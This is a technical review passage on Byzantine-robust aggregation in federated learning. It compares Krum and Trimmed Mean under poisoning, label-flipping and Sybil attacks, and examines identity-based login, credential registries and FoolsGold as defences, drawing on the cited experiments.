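Neither remedy lets the server tell an unusual honest participant from an attacker. Allouah and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the result of training. If honest gradients differ by up to G², as defined in the first section, then for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared gradient at the end is at least

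G²/4 · f/(n − 2f).

With 20 participants and four attackers, that is G²/12. More rounds, larger batches or a better aggregation rule can't reduce it, because the server again faces two cases it can't tell apart.

Karimireddy and colleagues found one way to avoid a similar bound. A large enough model may be able to fit every honest participant's data at once. All honest gradients then vanish at the same parameters, so honest participants disagree less as training proceeds, and attackers can deviate less without standing out. They proved that, under this assumption, training can reach a gradient of zero if the remaining disagreement is small enough relative to the malicious share. The assumption fails if honest participants need incompatible answers to the same input, however large the model is.

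### When plain averaging does better

When participants' data differ, the best choice is sometimes the plain mean instead of a robust rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied participants who have wrong labels but otherwise follow the procedure. These participants compute real gradients from their mislabeled data, so they cannot send −1,000 or a vector designed to cancel the others.

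As before, α is the malicious share and ζ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average. Plain averaging moves the result by α times the difference between the poisoned average and the honest one, so its squared error is at most α²A². The error that remains after long training is then of this order:

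- Plain averaging: α²A²
- Trimmed Mean: α²ζ²/(1 − 2α)²

Trimmed Mean has the advantage over averaging when honest participants have similar data, because ζ is then small. If their data differ so much that ζ is about as large as A, averaging has the better bound. Peng and colleagues proved that in that case no algorithm that treats participants alike can achieve an error of lower order than averaging's.

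The difference depends strongly on α, the fraction of participants with wrong labels. The factor 1/(1 − 2α)² is 1.6 when α is 10% and 25 when α is 40%.

Peng and colleagues tested ten participants, one of them with wrong labels, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the most extreme setting, each participant held a single class. Averaging then gave the best accuracy on both datasets, though lower than without an attack. Trimmed Mean failed with the neural networks. When participants had similar data, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules with a simple linear classifier. This agrees with the MNIST experiments of Yin and colleagues, whose participants also had similar data.

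At a 10% share, the bounds differ too little to explain an outright failure. The values that trimming removes explain more. Suppose ten honest participants each hold images of a different digit and train a linear classifier from scratch. Take a weight connecting one pixel to the digit 3. Only the participant with the threes sends a gradient that would raise this weight, while the other nine send small gradients that would lower it. With k = 1, Trimmed Mean drops the single raising value and keeps only lowering ones. The same happens for every digit, and the remaining values are nearly the same for all ten, so the model learns very little about telling digits apart.

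The case for averaging holds only with some outside assurance that participants run the prescribed procedure, since otherwise A has no limit and one participant can dictate the result. Peng and colleagues also did not test Krum.

### Rounds with few participants

The guarantees of both rules depend on which participants the server draws for each round. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of small samples by dividing CIFAR-10 unevenly among 20 participants and drawing either ten or two of them per round. They set f to the malicious share of the population times n, rounded down, because a real operator would not know how many attackers each sample contains.

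With two participants, Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 cannot hold, even for f = 0. In that case each score sums the distances to n − f − 2 = 0 neighbours, so both scores are zero. Under the original tie-breaking rule, Krum would then select the update from the participant with the smaller identifier.

In one run with a malicious share of 30%, Krum selected a malicious participant's model in round 7. Participants in this study sent whole trained models, so the selected model became the global model. In a single step, all but 32 of its 545,098 parameters became invalid values, and those 32 overflowed. Saranraj and colleagues also wrote a version that checks the condition first and, correctly, does not run with two participants.

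They did not test Trimmed Mean, but by its formula it would reduce to plain averaging with two participants, because the trimming fraction β is below 1/2 and k therefore rounds down to zero. Rounding can also remove the protection in larger rounds, such as one with nine participants and β = 0.1, where k is also zero.

Krum's condition holds comfortably with ten participants and f = 2, since 10 > 6. Krum reached 51.2% accuracy against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, but only 10.0%, the same as guessing, against attackers who reversed the honest gradient and matched its length. Saranraj and colleagues conclude that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

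That conclusion is correct, but their experiment does not test it in isolation. Four of the 20 participants were malicious, so a random sample of ten contains three or four attackers about 29% of the time. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one sample contains more than f = 2 attackers is about 97%. Some of Krum's failure may therefore come from rounds in which f was set too low.

Larger rounds make such accidents rarer. Suppose that 20% of a very large population is malicious and that the operator chooses the highest setting each rule allows:

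| | Krum, 10 per round | Trimmed Mean, 10 per round | Trimmed Mean, 50 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest setting | f = 3 | k = 4 | k = 24 |
| Chance of more attackers than that | 12% | 3.3% | about 2 in a million |
| Expected number of such rounds in 500 | 60 | 16 | 0.001 |

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* instead proposes storing every participant's latest update and aggregating all of them in each round. The malicious share then matches that of the whole population, but many stored updates are out of date. Saranraj and colleagues combined this method with the median and tested it with 500 participants, 50 of them active in each round. Accuracy was 8.6% after ten rounds and 20.6% after 40, whereas plain averaging without stored updates reached 30.3% after ten.

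### Setting f and β too low or too high

Trimmed Mean fails abruptly when k is set too low, as the running example showed with k = 1. Saranraj and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their own trimming rule, which withstood the same shares of malicious participants when its setting was higher.

Krum has slightly more slack because each score leaves out f + 1 updates, but it can also fail completely. Suppose that 17 honest participants send 0, and the operator sets f = 0 although there are three attackers. Two of them send −100 and the third sends −10. Each score now leaves out only one update:

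- An honest update scores 10² + 100² = 10,100.
- The update of −10 scores 17 · 10² + 90² = 9,800.

Krum outputs −10 because the two remote updates make that value look central. A rule based on distances to all the other updates fails in the same way. With f = 1, each score would leave out both remote updates, and Krum would output 0.

Setting f or k too high does gradual damage instead. With four attackers among 20 participants, Chen and colleagues' result implies that the robustness coefficient is at least 0.33 if the rule is set for four attackers and at least 1 if it is set for eight. With a higher k, Trimmed Mean also discards the values of a larger honest minority, as in the two-group example. With a higher f, Krum uses fewer neighbours to compute each score, and the upper bound on κ* rises from 7.8 at f = 4 to 17.5 at f = 8.

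An operator who follows Nayak's advice to leave a margin above the expected malicious share must also allow for rounds that happen to draw a larger share of malicious clients. If honest clients' data differ a lot, that margin makes the aggregate worse in every round, including rounds with no attackers.

### What Krum loses by using one update

Even with correct settings, Krum is limited by learning from only one participant in each round. On clean data with ten participants per round, Krum reached 34.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging. The median, which uses values from many participants, reached 61.8%.

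Krum did better with two participants per round than with ten, at 43.1%. Saranraj and colleagues attribute the lower score with ten to the nine updates that Krum discards, but Krum uses only one update per round in both cases. A more likely reason is that its choice between two participants is arbitrary, so all participants get selected over time, whereas with ten it keeps selecting those with the most typical data. Karimireddy and colleagues make the related point that, for training to converge, the rule should select honest participants about equally often.

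Krum also ignores how much data an update is based on. In the test with 500 participants, some had 13 images and others 288. After ten rounds, Krum scored 10.1%, no better than guessing, while averaging scored 30.3%. Krum reached 23.1% by round 40, but it had dropped to 11.6% along the way, perhaps because it picked a participant with very few images.

The outcome can depend on chance. Saranraj and colleagues ran CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, twice with the same data and the same wrong-label attack, changing only the random seed. One run improved steadily, while the other fell from 13.8% at round 10 to 2.0% at round 25. The aircraft-engine study also found large differences between runs under Krum, so a single good test run is weak evidence of how the next one will go.

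## Attackers who return after removal: the two rules with a cryptographic login

Krum and Trimmed Mean filter updates but do not remove participants. Both rules process each round separately and keep no record of whose updates they rejected. In the running example, Krum discards the two values of −4, but the same two attackers can send 0.7 in the next round, which Krum then selects.

An operator can have the server disconnect any participant that looks malicious. Neither rule can do this alone, and it lowers the malicious share in every later round as long as the removed attackers stay away. In an open system, a removed attacker can rejoin as a newcomer unless the server recognises it.

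In their survey *Adaptive Adversaries in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and Yip (2025) built an attack that exploits this gap. Most earlier work on adaptive attackers had them tune a single attack, for example by balancing the harm an update does against how unusual it looks. In the survey, attackers switch to a different attack after the server removes them. Szeląg, Chin and Yip report that Krum and Trimmed Mean did not withstand this, and that later improvements to the two rules do not address it.

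The attack undermines the removal step more than the aggregation rules. If the server never disconnects anyone, attackers gain nothing by reconnecting, because they can change tactics without leaving. The bounds on a rule's output in a single round also hold regardless of who the attackers are, as long as there are no more of them than the rule is set to tolerate.

### How identity-based identification works

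A follow-up by Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, adds a cryptographic login in which a participant proves that it holds the secret key for the identity it claims. This lets the server recognise a participant it has already removed.

With ordinary public-key cryptography, the server also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a given identity, usually a certificate from a trusted third party. Identity-based schemes need no certificate because the identity, which can be any string of characters, serves as the public key (Chin and Chia, 2020, *An Identity Based-Identification Scheme With Tight Security Against Active and Concurrent Adversaries*).

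The login uses TNC-IBI, a scheme that Chia, Chin and Yip (2021) describe in *A Pairing-Free Identity-Based Identification Scheme with Tight Security Using Modified-Schnorr Signatures*. A participant's secret key is the system operator's digital signature on that participant's identity. The scheme builds on the simpler Schnorr signature, which is enough to show how the login works.

In this example, every power and product is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced to their remainder after division by 11.

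1. **Setup.** The server picks a master secret key, 7, and publishes the master public key, 2⁷ = 13.
2. **Key extraction.** A participant states its identity. The server picks a random number, 5, and computes 2⁵ = 9. It puts this 9 and the identity through a hash function, which turns them into another number, say 3. The participant's secret key is 5 + 3 · 7 = 26, which reduces to 4. The server sends the participant this key and the 9.
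3. **Commitment.** To log in, the participant picks a new random number, 6, and sends 2⁶ = 18, along with its identity and the 9.
4. **Challenge.** The server replies with a random number, 10.
5. **Response.** The participant multiplies the challenge by its secret key and adds its random number. The result is 6 + 10 · 4 = 46, which reduces to 2.
6. **Verification.** The server computes 9 · 13³ = 16, which equals 2 raised to the participant's secret key. It then checks that 2 raised to the response equals 18 · 16¹⁰. Both sides are 4, so it accepts.

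Anyone can compute the 16 in the last step from the identity, the 9 and the master public key, so no certificate is needed. With numbers this small, anyone could also work back from 16 to the secret key of 4. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and no practical way is known to recover the key from numbers that large on an ordinary computer.

A participant without the secret key can pass only by guessing the challenge before committing. Recording an earlier login does not help, because the server picks a new challenge each time. The random number in the commitment keeps the response from revealing the secret key.

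TNC-IBI modifies the signature to get a tighter security proof and adds two values to the master public key. Szeląg and colleagues run it on the standard elliptic curve NIST256p to keep the computation light enough for small devices.

### Where a ban takes effect

A banned participant still holds a valid key and can answer the challenge correctly, so none of these six steps keeps it out. Immediate revocation requires an extra mechanism, such as the mediator in *Efficient and Provable Secure Pairing-Free Security-Mediated Identity-Based Identification Schemes* by Chin, Tan and colleagues. In a security-mediated scheme, a user needs the mediator's cooperation for every transaction, so the mediator can cut the user off by refusing.

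In Szeląg and colleagues' system, the server that combines the updates also issues the keys and checks the responses, so it can enforce a ban by keeping a list of removed identities and rejecting their logins. In their published log, the server authenticates a participant, then assigns it to round 1 and sends it the model. A participant that fails the login receives no model, and the server never passes its updates to Krum or Trimmed Mean.

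Banning an attacker does not remove the effect of any malicious updates that the rule has already let into the model. *FedUP* (2025) addresses this problem by pruning the model to remove the influence of participants that a detector has identified as malicious.

### The diabetes experiment

Szeląg and colleagues tested the login with 20 participants and one server over 50 rounds. The model, a small neural network with layers of 8, 16 and 8 units, predicted whether a person has diabetes from their answers to a 2015 US health survey. Each participant held an equal share of 70,692 responses.

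The attackers first sent Gaussian noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Each attacker that the server detected and disconnected immediately tried to reconnect. It then used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which stays within the spread of honest values, with a shift of 0.9 standard deviations. Because the attackers returned one by one, rather than all at a fixed point as in the earlier survey, it is harder to link a newcomer to an earlier removal.

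| | Krum | Trimmed Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the run, no login | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Final accuracy, no login | 0.505 | 0.581 |
| Final accuracy, with login | 0.74 | 0.746 |

The two classes are equally common in this dataset, so guessing scores about 0.5. Krum without the login therefore ended up no better than guessing. Its accuracy partly recovered after each wave of returning attackers, but to a lower level each time. Trimmed Mean also recovered between waves but soon lost the gain.

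The login raised final accuracy by 0.235 for Krum and 0.165 for Trimmed Mean. These gains depend heavily on when the last wave of attackers arrived, because accuracy rose and fell throughout the runs without a login. In those runs, the two rules had almost the same average accuracy, so the 0.076 gap between their final scores probably reflects timing more than robustness. The final scores with the login are only 0.06 to 0.07 higher than those averages.

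The preprint gives no accuracy for a run without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy lost to the attackers the login restored. It also mentions no repeated runs, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.746 could be due to chance.

### How many attackers there were

Szeląg and colleagues do not state the number of attackers, the value of f for Krum or the trimming fraction for Trimmed Mean, so a reader cannot tell whether either rule's guarantee applied.

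The shift of 0.9 standard deviations suggests that nine of the 20 participants were attackers, rather than eight. Baruch and colleagues set the shift so that just enough honest values lie beyond the malicious ones to form a majority with them. Nine attackers need two of the 11 honest values, or 18%, to lie beyond their own. In a normal distribution, 18% of values lie more than 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. With eight attackers, the same calculation gives a shift of 0.67.

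Nine is also the largest number of attackers that leaves an honest majority among 20, a limit Szeląg and colleagues describe as a common assumption in the field. The count of nine is only an inference, since they may have picked 0.9 for another reason. If there were nine attackers, Krum was outside its guarantee from the start, because it tolerates at most eight among 20.

### Why Trimmed Mean fluctuated at first

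With the login in place, training under Krum was steady from the start, while Trimmed Mean's accuracy fluctuated before it settled. Szeląg and colleagues explain that the server did not detect every attacker immediately. Trimmed Mean removes the same number of values from both ends, so when most of the malicious values are at one end, some remain.

The noise in this experiment was lopsided in this way, because with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, about 84% of it is positive. Suppose there were nine attackers, honest values were near zero, and the server dropped the four highest and four lowest values. For a typical parameter, seven or eight malicious values would be at the top, so three or four of them would survive. If the noise had been centred on zero, the malicious values would have split about evenly between the two ends, and trimming would have removed nearly all of them.

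This can only do serious damage if k is smaller than the number of attackers, because otherwise every value left after trimming lies within the honest range. The explanation therefore suggests that the trimming fraction was too low for the attack. Accuracy settled once the server had banned the attackers, which reduced the malicious share to a level the trimming could handle.

### From a rejected update to a ban

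Szeląg and colleagues acknowledge that the login depends on something else to decide whom to ban, and they treat Krum and Trimmed Mean as the detectors. Neither rule was designed for detection, and the preprint does not explain how the server turned their output into a decision to disconnect someone.

Krum selects one update per round and leaves out the rest without classifying them as malicious. With 20 participants, a server that banned everyone whose update was left out would ban 19 in the first round, so the experiment must have used some other criterion for banning.

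One option is to ban the participants with the highest Krum scores. In the running example, this works when the attackers send −4, because each of them scores 47.09 while no honest participant scores above 0.70. But if both attackers send 0.7, the scores are:

| Update | Sender | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (three copies) | one honest, two malicious | 0.09 each |
| 1.0 | honest | 0.19 |
| 1.1 | honest | 0.21 |
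| 1.3 | honest | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | honest | 0.70 |

A server that bans the two participants with the highest scores now removes the honest ones who sent 1.3 and 1.6. Two of the remaining five participants are malicious, so the malicious share rises from 29% to 40%. Krum's condition also no longer holds, because it requires at least seven participants for f = 2. A login would then make this worse by keeping the two honest participants out permanently.

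Trimmed Mean is even harder to use as a detector, because it accepts or rejects individual values. If 20 honest participants have similar data and k = 4, the rule drops eight of the 20 values for every parameter, so each participant loses about 40% of its values. A ban rule would have to look for participants who lose many more than that, and honest participants with unusual data would be the most likely to be banned by mistake.

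Szeląg and colleagues divided the data equally, which makes such accidents less likely than in a federation of hospitals with different patients. They do not report how many honest participants the server banned. Readers cannot infer the number from the final accuracies of about 0.74, because on a task this simple, losing several honest participants might have little effect on the model.

The order of the attacks also helped the detector. The attackers started with easily noticed noise, so the server could ban them before they tried anything subtler. If they had begun with the second attack, Krum would have had trouble detecting them, because updates shifted by less than one standard deviation tend to get the best scores. The login does not stop attackers who are never detected, because they have no need to reconnect.

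### A ban rule with published error counts

*Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022) includes the kind of detail missing from the diabetes experiment. The server measures the accuracy of each participant's model and flags any whose accuracy is too far below the average. It disconnects a participant after three flags within ten rounds.

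The detector's test on CIFAR-10 had ten participants, two of them malicious, and ran for 16 rounds, which gave 32 malicious updates and 128 honest ones for each type of attack. When the attackers trained on random labels, the detector flagged 16 of the malicious updates and three of the honest ones. Against "lazy" participants, who returned the server's model unchanged, a version that also checked each class separately flagged six of the malicious updates and three of the honest ones.

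Three false alarms in 128 is a rate of 2.3%, and the risk of a wrongful ban accumulates over many rounds because bans are permanent. If errors were independent from round to round, a server that banned participants at their first flag would have about a 69% chance of removing an honest participant within 50 rounds. Requiring three flags in ten rounds would cut this to less than 2%.

The stricter rule also lets more attackers stay. A participant whose updates the server flags half the time has a 95% chance of getting at least three flags in ten rounds. At the lazy participants' rate of six in 32, the chance is about 28%.

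The assumption of independent errors is too optimistic when participants have different data. An honest participant with an unusual dataset may look suspicious every round, so counting flags over time does not protect it. Valadi and colleagues gave all participants similar data and left this case for later work. *FedUP* tests what happens when the detector mistakes an honest participant for an attacker, and notes that removing that participant can harm the model.

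Valadi and colleagues tested their ban only on the lazy participants, and it did not improve accuracy, which averaged 79.3% over the ten classes with or without the ban. The average was 80.4% when nobody was malicious. With so few flags, the server may have banned the lazy participants late or not at all. A ban also cannot replace the data that they fail to contribute, which may account for much of the drop in accuracy.

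### What the login adds to a list of names

The diabetes experiment compared a system that let removed attackers return with one that kept them out. It did not test a plain blocklist, in which participants state a name and the server refuses banned names. The attackers apparently came back under their old identities, since the login recognised them. If so, a plain blocklist would have stopped them too, and the improvement in accuracy is evidence for banning attackers rather than for the cryptographic login.

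With a plain blocklist, a banned attacker can return by claiming to be an honest hospital and take its place in training. If the server then detects the attack, it bans the hospital. A cryptographic login prevents this impersonation as long as only the hospital can obtain the hospital's key.

The published logs do not show any check of that kind. The participant sends the server an identity, receives the secret key for that identity, and uses the key to answer the challenge. A successful login therefore proves that the participant has the key the server just sent it, but the logs contain no evidence that it was entitled to the identity. An attacker could ask for the hospital's key in the same way, unless the server refuses to issue a key twice. If the connection is unencrypted, anyone listening can also copy the key.

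A banned attacker can get around the login even more simply by inventing a new identity. The identity in the log, 909bbfae-9d48-4e19-b105-96ed0625ac38, has the format of a randomly generated identifier, and any computer can generate another instantly. The new identity would not be on the server's list of banned identities, and if the server issues keys to anyone who asks, the attacker could log in as a newcomer with a valid key.

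Szeląg and colleagues expect their method to work where attackers have difficulty changing or replacing their identities, such as in cloud environments, depending on how the operator configures security. Chia, Chin and Yip define the login for a "publicly verifiable identity string". The scheme lets someone prove that they hold the key for such a string, but the operator has to make the string hard to replace, for instance by requiring a credential from an outside authority.

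IEEE Access published a peer-reviewed version of the work in September 2025, and its abstract draws the same conclusions as the preprint. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Szeląg and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could add the missing comparisons. A useful test would run the same attack against a plain blocklist, then let the attackers start with the subtler attack or return under new identities, and count the honest participants banned in each case.

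## Attackers who register many identities: the two rules and a credential check

A server can ban an attacker for good only if new identities are hard to get. If they are easy to get, an attacker can also join under several names at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. Both Krum and Trimmed Mean need an honest majority among the updates, so an attacker with enough identities can defeat either rule without carefully crafted updates.

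Suppose that the adversary behind the two values of −4 registers three more false participants. The server now receives 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and five copies of −4. Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 caps f at 3, so each score counts five neighbours:

- Each −4 has four copies at distance zero, and its fifth neighbour is 0.7. Its score is 4.7² ≈ 22.1.
- The best-scoring honest update is 0.7. It has four honest neighbours and one −4, which gives 1.42 + 22.09 ≈ 23.5.

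Krum therefore outputs −4. Trimmed Mean can drop at most four values at each end, which leaves −4 and 0.7, so it outputs −1.65. Plain averaging gives −1.43. All three results have the wrong sign, and the plain average has the smallest error. With a sixth Sybil, both rules would output whatever number the attacker chose, in this case −4.

If the server removes the five Sybils before it aggregates, both rules work again. With five updates left and both rules set to tolerate one attacker, Krum outputs 1.1 and Trimmed Mean outputs 1.13, while the honest average is 1.14. The server cannot get this improvement from the ten numbers alone, because it needs information about who sent them.

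### Why identities are free without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that a large distributed system cannot reliably tell one participant with many names from many participants unless an authority vouches for them. He considered two ways to do this without an authority, and both fail under realistic conditions.

The first is to test each newcomer's resources, for example by setting a computational puzzle. An attacker with as much computing power as 100 of the weakest honest participants can solve 100 puzzles and present 100 identities. The server also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise even a weak attacker can solve puzzles one after another on the same machine and collect as many identities as it likes. Simultaneous testing is impractical when participants join at different times.

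The second is to let accepted participants vouch for newcomers. If q vouchers are enough, q attackers who have already joined can vouch for an unlimited number of false identities.

Even a partial failure reduces the number of attackers a system can tolerate. Douceur calculated that if a system tolerates a faulty share φ of all identities, and each attacker can present g identities, it tolerates attackers only up to a share of about φ/g of the participants. Krum tolerates eight malicious updates out of 20, so two attackers with four identities each reach that limit.

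Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For instance, a server that allows one participant per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. An explicit authority must make sure that nobody gets two identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this usually takes a manual or in-person check, which can be costly or slow in a large system.

### How the credential check works

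Hospitals are a convenient case, because public authorities already license them. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, built a system that uses this fact:

1. A hospital creates a pair of cryptographic keys and shows its licence to an issuer, such as a licensing board or a health ministry.
2. The issuer verifies the hospital and signs a credential that links the hospital's address in the system to an issue date and an expiry date.
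3. A registry checks the signature and the dates, then adds the address to its list of authorised senders. The registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on a ledger shared by many computers.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the model and computes a digest of its update, a short string that in practice no other update will match. It records the digest in the registry, which rejects unauthorised senders.
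5. The hospital sends the update itself directly to the server. The server computes the digest again and discards the update unless it matches what that hospital registered for the round.
6. The server applies its aggregation rule to the remaining updates.

Three checks can stop a Sybil. The registry rejects forged credentials and digests from unauthorised addresses, and the server discards any update without a registered digest. The digest also prevents a participant from replacing its update after registration or sending one in another hospital's name.

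The registry checks the issue date and accepts only credentials issued after the latest revocation. Credentials on the ledger are public, so without this check anyone could copy an old one and submit it again after the issuer had revoked it.

In the diabetes experiment, according to the logs, a server sent a key to a participant that had only stated an identity. Here the issuer examines documents before signing, so an attacker must deceive or corrupt the issuer to get a new identity.

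### Four assumptions and the limits of the proof

Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from a sender without a valid credential can affect the model, provided that:

- the issuer is honest and nobody else has its signing key;
- nobody can forge a signature or find two updates with the same digest;
- the ledger keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction;
- the server follows the procedure and combines exactly the updates that the registry admitted.

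The argument is about access control. An attacker cannot get onto the list because it cannot produce the issuer's signature. The ledger prevents it from posing as a listed address, and the server ignores unlisted addresses.

The proof does not establish whether an admitted update is any good, so it does not cover insiders. It also does not cover a corrupt issuer, attempts to extract private data from updates, or an attacker who floods the ledger with requests. Flooding is cheap because the ledger software detects that a request will fail before the attacker has to pay for it.

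The fourth assumption means that the hospitals still have to trust the server. They can see in the ledger which updates the registry admitted, but not whether the server combined exactly those updates. Verifying that would take additional cryptography or special hardware.

### Ten simulated hospitals under attack

The experiment used MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one hospital system. Tertulino and colleagues divided 546,028 adult admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small neural network (4,225 parameters) to predict which patients died in hospital. In one of the random divisions, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

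Only 2.16% of the admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 97.8% of the time. The study therefore reports AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen admission that ended in death than to a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means the model tends to rank admissions in reverse.

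Training lasted 50 rounds. From round 10, between 2 and 15 Sybils joined the ten hospitals, which made them 17% to 60% of the participants. They used three strategies:

- Identical Sybils all sent the same random vector.
- Noisy Sybils each added their own random noise to a shared vector. In the main test, the noise was as large as the vector itself.
- Label-flipping Sybils trained normally on 5,000 real records, but with deaths marked as survivals and survivals as deaths.

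Krum and Trimmed Mean received the true number of Sybils as their setting, or the highest value allowed if the true number was too large. These were the results without the credential check:

| Sybils' strategy | Share of participants | AUC with Krum | AUC with Trimmed Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 33% | same as without an attack | same as without an attack |
| Identical | 50% | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
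| Noisy | 50% | 0.897 | 0.790 |
| Label-flipping | 33% | 0.889 | 0.879 |
| Label-flipping | 50% | 0.113 | 0.191 |

Krum fails against ten identical Sybils because nine of the ten distances in a Sybil's score are zero, as in the running example.

Noise removes that advantage because when each Sybil adds its own, the expected squared distance between two Sybils is 2 × 4,225 = 8,450. The honest updates are much closer together, so Krum picks an honest one even though half the participants are malicious. Trimmed Mean does worse because it keeps only the two middle values of each parameter, and these can include Sybil values. Some of the noise cancels out, which may be why Trimmed Mean's AUC fell only to 0.790.

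Mitra and colleagues found a similar difference in their aircraft-engine study when two of four airlines were malicious. The average error in remaining engine life was 24 cycles with Krum and 84 with Trimmed Mean, which was no better than plain averaging. Neither rule offers a guarantee when half the participants are malicious, and an attacker who knows that the server uses Krum can leave out the noise.

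Krum's AUC of 0.113 against label-flipping Sybils is worse than a random model's. Reversing the Krum-trained model's ranking would give an AUC of 0.887, about as good as a model trained without an attack. The Sybils had trained the model properly on the wrong labels, and Krum apparently chose their updates. Plain averaging scored 0.250 under the same attack, so both rules did worse than no protection.

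The good results at a 33% share do not guarantee protection against a more careful minority. The random vectors were far larger than honest updates, and none of the Sybils optimised their updates against the rule. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, attackers who kept their updates close to the honest ones caused serious damage with 20% of the participants.

### What the check achieves against Sybils

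With the credential check in place, the registry rejected all 15,785 digests that Sybils tried to record during training. The server then averaged the admitted updates, weighted by the number of records at each hospital. The AUC was 0.873 with identical Sybils, compared with 0.874 without an attack. At a 60% share, it was 0.870 with noisy Sybils and 0.869 with label-flipping ones. The check works equally well against every strategy because it does not depend on the content of a Sybil's update.

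Tertulino and colleagues also combined the check with the coordinate-wise median. This combination gave an AUC of 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils, whereas the median alone had failed at 50%. They did not test Krum or Trimmed Mean with the check.

This gap in the evidence hardly matters for Sybils. If the registry admits no Sybil, any aggregation rule receives the same updates as it would without an attack, so it produces the same model. Krum and Trimmed Mean would therefore score about 0.02 higher than plain averaging, as they did in the runs without Sybils.

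That advantage over averaging is unusual, since both rules did worse than averaging in the earlier image experiments with heterogeneous data. Here, averaging lost accuracy over many rounds in some runs. When Tertulino and colleagues used a separate set of records to decide when to stop training, averaging reached 0.889, which removed most of the difference.

Once the check is in place, the operator has to change the settings, which now only need to cover insiders. An operator who expected ten Sybils might have run Krum with f = 8. If that setting were kept for the ten real hospitals, each score would count 10 − 8 − 2 = 0 neighbours, and Krum would choose arbitrarily.

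The analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that a lower setting also improves the guarantees. With ten hospitals, lowering f from 3 to 1 reduces the upper bound on Krum's robustness coefficient from 10.2 to 6.6. For Trimmed Mean, the exact coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.125. These figures assume that the number of insiders is no higher than the new setting.

### Hospitals with valid credentials and bad updates

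Tertulino and colleagues tested insiders by having the largest one or two hospitals flip the labels in their own data. There were no Sybils in these runs. Each result is an average over three random seeds:

| | One insider | Two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Check with plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Check with median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The runs behind these averages differed widely. With two insiders, plain averaging ended at 0.810 in one run and at about 0.2 in the other two. The insiders also had more influence than their share of the hospitals, because averaging gave more weight to hospitals with more records. In one division of the data, the largest hospital had 19% of all admissions. A dishonest hospital could gain even more weight by overstating its number of records, but this would not help it against Krum or Trimmed Mean, which don't use record counts.

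The logical argument about Sybils does not apply to insiders, because insiders' updates do reach the aggregation rule. How Krum and Trimmed Mean would handle those updates is an empirical question that the experiment does not answer.

In the running example, a single attacker who obtains a valid credential and sends −4 alongside the five honest values does little harm. With f = 1, Krum outputs 1.0, while Trimmed Mean drops −4 and 1.6 and outputs 1.03. But the attacker can instead send 0.7, and no identity check will detect that.

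The median's result is a good guide to Trimmed Mean if the operator trims heavily. With ten hospitals and k = 4, Trimmed Mean is the same as the median. An operator who expects two insiders might choose k = 2, which averages six values, but nobody has tested that setting here.

The closest evidence for Krum is its AUC of 0.889 when label-flipping Sybils made up a third of the participants. Two insiders out of ten are a smaller share, but they used their own datasets, which were much larger than the 5,000 borrowed records each Sybil trained on. Krum also failed against wrong labels in the MNIST experiment by Allouah and colleagues, where honest participants had very different data. Krum would probably cope with the two hospitals, but the experiment does not establish this.

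Even the result for the median covers only one simple kind of insider. Tertulino and colleagues did not test insiders who cooperate on a targeted attack or tailor their updates to the aggregation rule.

### FoolsGold: treating similarity as a warning

Where no authority can issue credentials, the server can look for Sybils by their behaviour. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too much alike. It assumes that Sybils send more similar updates than honest participants do, because Sybils share a goal and honest participants have different data.

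The server does the following in each round:

1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two totals. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It finds each participant's highest similarity to anyone else. If an honest participant happens to resemble a Sybil, a correction called pardoning reduces the penalty, because the Sybils usually resemble each other even more.
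4. It subtracts the highest remaining similarity from 1, then rescales the results so that the largest is 1. Call the result a.
5. It gives the participant a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5, or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1.

The last step pushes most weights to one extreme or the other. A participant whose value of *a* is below about 0.38 has no influence, and one whose value is above about 0.62 has full influence. Without this step, an attacker could make up for a small weight by adding more Sybils.

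Fung and colleagues tested Sybil attacks on MNIST with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. With plain averaging, two Sybils who labelled every 1 as a 7 made the model misread 96.2% of the 1s. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so the Sybils outnumbered it two to one. FoolsGold prevented the same attack even with 990 Sybils against the ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, which was given the true number of Sybils, worked when they made up at most 33% of participants and failed above that.

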